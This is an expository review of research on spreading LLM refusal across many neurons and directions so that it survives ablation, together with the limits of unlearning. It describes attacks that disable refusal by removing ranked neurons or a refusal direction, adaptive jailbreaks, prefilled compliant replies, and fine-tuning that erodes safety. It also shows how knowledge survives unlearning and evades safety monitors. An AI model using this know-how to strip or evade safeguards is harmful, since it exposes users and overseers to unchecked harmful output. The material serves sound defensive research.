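Random dropout trains a network to tolerate typical losses of neurons, but an attacker can choose which neurons to remove to do the most damage. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 0.1 to refusal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 0.5. With 15% dropout and the usual rescaling, refusal fails only if six or more of the ten are dropped at once, which happens about once in 700 training steps. Training therefore does little to spread refusal to other neurons, and an attacker who removes all ten disables it completely. If training instead removes the same ten at every step, the model has to learn to refuse without them.

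Xie and colleagues combine both kinds of removal in a method they call Distributed Safety Alignment. They first estimate how much silencing each feed-forward neuron would worsen the model's ability to produce refusals. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, while keeping the 8,000 neurons with the largest estimated effect silent. They apply 15% dropout to the rest, with a new random draw for every neuron at every token. After training, every neuron is available again.

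The silenced neurons output zero during training, so their weights stay almost unchanged. When the mask is removed, they can contribute as they did before, alongside whatever the other neurons have learned. Ideally, this creates an OR circuit in which either group can produce a refusal.

Dropout on the remaining neurons discourages the model from relying on a new small group, because it penalises large individual contributions. Xie and colleagues connect this penalty to robustness. If neuron j contributes cⱼ to a refusal margin r, then removing any K neurons leaves a margin of at least

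r − √(K · Σcⱼ²)

If 100 neurons contribute 0.01 each, r is 1 and Σcⱼ² is 0.01, so at least 0.5 remains after losing any 25 of them. If a single neuron contributes everything, Σcⱼ² is 1 and losing that neuron can leave nothing. The formula assumes that contributions are additive and that the remaining neurons do not respond to the loss.

The table shows the number of harmful answers to 313 requests after the top 3,700 neurons were removed. Xie and colleagues ranked the neurons again for each trained model, so the test did not just repeat the removals used in training. SafeNeuron is an earlier method that freezes neurons important for safety to encourage the model to develop other routes to refusal.

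| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
| Phi-4 14B | 273 | 128 | 69 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 | 23 | 23 | 11 |

The new method does best on every model, but its lead over ordinary safety training is much smaller on Llama and Gemma than on Qwen.

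Xie and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B with plain fine-tuning, which used neither the mask nor dropout, and with only one of the two. These versions gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers, while the full method, which used both, gave 9. The full method gave 270 fewer harmful answers than the original model, and plain fine-tuning accounts for at least 241 of that reduction. The further reduction from combining the mask and dropout is valuable, but much smaller than a comparison with ordinary safety training, which left 245 harmful answers, would suggest. Plain fine-tuning is the closer control because the ordinary safety training used its own published settings, so the gap between 245 and 9 reflects more than the presence or absence of redundancy.

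Silencing too few neurons in training can also give a misleadingly good score. With a mask of 1,000 neurons, Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers in the main test, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless requests. When the neurons to remove were ranked another way, it gave 168 harmful answers. With a mask of 8,000, it answered all the harmless requests and gave at most 9 harmful answers under each of three rankings. Xie and colleagues chose 8,000 based on these results, which may make the final figures slightly optimistic.

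General ability did not decline. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 59% to 63% on science questions and from 74% to 81% on mathematics problems. Ordinary safety training raised the mathematics score to 78%, so much of that gain probably came from the training examples. Removing 3,700 neurons from the finished model changed both scores by less than 1.5 points, so the model did not keep refusing simply because the removal had broken it.

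The method worked less well on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images. On a test with unsafe pictures, harmful answers after neuron removal fell only from 243 to 231. The model was poorly protected before any removal, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how safe the original model is.

### Searching again as refusal moves

A fixed mask covers only the neurons that mattered at the start, but refusal may come to depend on others as training changes the network. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the search for these neurons every 200 training steps. In each layer, it trains a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests, then marks the 5% of neurons the classifier relies on most.

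Training then teaches the model to refuse both when all its neurons are active and when the marked ones are silenced. Another loss term keeps its outputs similar in the two conditions. When other neurons take over refusal, the next search can find and silence those too.

The model learns an ordinary task at the same time, such as judging whether a film review is positive. When the safety and task updates conflict, as they often do, the method picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other. For example, if it picks (−1, 2) and the other update is (1, 0), the picked update becomes (0, 2).

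Gao and colleagues removed safety-related neurons from versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had trained with different parts of the method.

| Training | Harmful answers after neuron removal | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 93% |
| Refusal training only | 71% | 92% |
| Without the term that keeps outputs similar | 78% | 89% |
| Without the correction for conflicting updates | 80% | 59% |
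| Neurons chosen once, by SafeNeuron's method | 29% | 92% |
| Full method | 4% | 92% |

Repeating the search makes a large difference, but silencing neurons without the term that keeps outputs similar worked no better than refusal training alone. This complicates the explanation that other neurons take over simply because the main ones are missing.

The results also conflict with those of Xie and colleagues on plain refusal training, which left harmful answers at 71% here but at no more than 12% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models, training data and removal methods all differ, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

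Gao and colleagues also offer a proof, but it shows little about redundancy, so the evidence for their method comes from their experiments. They assume that an attacker succeeds by exploiting any one of s safety neurons, each with probability α, which gives a success rate of 1 − (1 − α)ˢ. For ten neurons and α = 0.1, this is 65%, and it rises as more neurons support safety. If the neurons were true backups, the attacker would have to defeat all ten, and the chance of that with independent attempts would be αˢ, or one in 10 billion. They also assume that the attacker can't reach the neurons silenced in training, although these are active again in the finished model.

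Coalson and Hong apply the same idea to directions. Each round of their method has three steps:

- It finds a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model.
- It removes that direction and all those from earlier rounds whenever the model processes a harmful request.
- It trains the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original.

They ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted attacks on a separate set of requests. They call the result "fail-closed", after safety equipment that denies access when a part breaks.

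A comparison on Llama 3 8B shows why each round has to remove the earlier directions as well. Coalson and Hong tested a variant of the method in which each round removed only the newest direction. In both the variant and the model from the full method, five of the ten directions caused substantial refusal of harmless requests when added one at a time. But when Coalson and Hong removed all ten together, the variant answered 97% of harmful requests, while the model from the full method answered 1%. Each direction's ability to trigger refusal therefore reveals little about whether the model has a backup.

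### True redundancy or a moved bottleneck

The 1% result largely repeats the conditions of training, because the model had learned to refuse with these same directions removed. A separate test is more informative. Coalson and Hong used the gradient-based search from their training to find a direction whose removal led Llama 3 8B to answer 17% of harmful requests after fail-closed training, compared with 93% before it. With a simpler defence, which trains models to recover after a reply has begun badly, the model answered 16%. Across four models and two ways of finding the direction, the average rate was 2.5% with fail-closed training and between 5.5% and 22.4% with the other defences.

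The best check for neurons is to remove the most important ones, rank the rest again and repeat. Xie and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B after their training.

| Neurons removed in total | Harmful answers out of 313 |
|---|---|
| About 3,700 | 9 |
| 7,401 | 38 |
| 10,191 | 39 |

The model still refused most requests after the second and third rounds, so refusal had not simply moved to one new group of neurons. Another test measured how many neurons had to be removed before refusal weakened by a set amount. The number was 183 for the original model and 8,004 for the trained one. Training silenced almost exactly 8,004 neurons, so it may protect refusal only against removing about as many neurons as the mask covers, although one measurement cannot establish this. Repeating both tests on the plainly fine-tuned model would show how much the mask and dropout contribute.

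Gao and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the defence works. After five rounds of finding and removing neurons, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 9% of the time with the defence and 83% without it. When the search could also detect nonlinear combinations of neurons, the rates were 5% and 75%.

But neurons that back each other up can still share a bottleneck. With the refusal direction removed, Qwen2.5-7B gave 299 harmful answers before Distributed Safety Alignment and 289 after it. Not every model has this weakness, since the same comparison in Llama 3.2 3B showed a drop from 133 to 17.

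The earlier example with 1,000 copies suggests an explanation for Qwen. Each feed-forward neuron adds its output to the running total along one fixed direction. Thousands of neurons can share the same direction, and removing that direction then cancels all their outputs. Adding outputs along several independent directions requires at least as many neurons as directions.

This could also be why training against the loss of directions seems to help against the loss of neurons. Coalson and Hong silenced neurons that mattered for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In three of four original models, at least 85% of harmful requests succeeded before general accuracy had fallen by 8%. After fail-closed training, the success rate exceeded 85% only once accuracy had fallen by about 19%. Some of this protection may come from a greater overlap between refusal and general ability, so that removing refusal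 does more damage to general ability even if refusal has no extra copies.

### Prompts, retraining and larger models

A jailbreak changes the input and leaves every component in place, so backup components help only if the prompt doesn't suppress them all. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak on five models and optimised three of them directly against each defended model. The defended models gave harmful replies 1.6% of the time on average, compared with about 28% for the original models. The best competing defence, which trains against disturbances to internal activations, averaged 2.1%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the competing defence made models refuse harmless requests more often.

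Some failures don't show in the averages. One type of jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B. When the reply already began with compliant words, Llama 3 8B gave harmful content more than 83% of the time. Fail-closed training also made Llama 2 7B answer fewer harmless requests that look harmful, down from 72% to 46%, although general accuracy across the five models fell only from 63.4% to 62.9%.

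The new directions do not fail independently. In Llama 3 8B, five of them were active on harmful requests, and jailbreaks weakened all five by 10% to 58%. Enough of the signal usually remained for the model to refuse. The other five directions were barely active, so the ten rounds of training produced fewer than ten working backups.

Backup routes to refusal may also all depend on a single earlier judgement that the request is harmful. If a prompt hides its purpose well enough to prevent that judgement, every route receives the same wrong input. Coalson and Hong describe some remaining failures that fit this explanation, in which the model did not recognise the harm in a disguised request.

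Retraining is a different threat. The experiments above test prompts and the removal of parts, so they do not show whether spread-out refusal would survive later fine-tuning on harmful examples. A simple calculation suggests that spreading alone may not help. Suppose n units together contribute c to refusal, and each has an activation and an outgoing weight of √(c/n). A training step of size η that pushes against refusal changes each outgoing weight by η√(c/n). The total contribution then falls by

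n · η√(c/n) · √(c/n) = ηc

The number of units cancels out. An ablation has to find the units one by one, but training adjusts all of them at once.

The tested models have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems. Coalson and Hong also excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, which may refuse in ways that a set of directions does not capture.

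### When the redundant behaviour is unwanted

Redundancy protects whatever a network has stored more than once, including knowledge that developers want to remove. Developers who try to make a model unlearn that knowledge face the same obstacle as an attacker trying to remove refusal that is spread across the network. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that models encode facts across many parameters and entangle them with other knowledge, so removing one fact can damage others.

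Suppose a model holds ten separate copies of a fact, and an unlearning method has an independent 90% chance of removing each one. It will remove all ten only about 35% of the time. An audit can also miss what remains. If one of ten possible routes to the fact still works and the audit tries three at random, it will miss the working route 70% of the time.

Recent studies have found many ways in which knowledge can survive unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) gives the example of Stephen King's birth year. Training can stop a model from writing "1947", yet the model may still choose the right letter in a multiple-choice question, because training never suppressed that letter. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that unlearned models still recalled answers to reworded questions, and that the correct answer reappeared in their middle layers.

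*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing knowledge in one language does not necessarily remove it in others, and can even strengthen harmful content in those other languages.

These results do not prove that the models hold several copies of a fact. The Stephen King example would look the same if the model stored the date once and could express it in two ways, and training had blocked only one of them. To show that a second copy exists, researchers would have to disable one source of the fact and show that another still supplies it.

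A single source that feeds many outputs is best removed before the routes to those outputs divide, whereas separate copies each have to be found. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a place to remove a shared source in the middle layers, where the same idea produces similar activations in different languages. Changing only the late layers leaves the knowledge in earlier ones, while changing the earliest layers damages the model's ability to process other languages.

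Spreading refusal out can also make mistakes harder to correct. If the training examples include refusals of requests that a model should have answered, dropout and masking will create backups for those refusals too. Spread-out behaviour is also harder to monitor. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* used the activations of a small set of safety neurons to build a safeguard, and a monitor of this kind could miss behaviour that has moved to other neurons.

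A low score on the original question doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that some methods move probability from the forbidden answer to closely related ones, so the original answer's score drops almost to zero although the knowledge remains. A credible test would therefore cover rewordings, other languages, related answers and questions that use the fact as one step in a longer chain. It would also repeat these checks after rounding the weights, since 4-bit storage can bring back forgotten knowledge. Even then, passing would show only that the tested ways of retrieving the knowledge no longer work. Most of the experiments in the 2025 survey used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how well unlearning works in larger ones.
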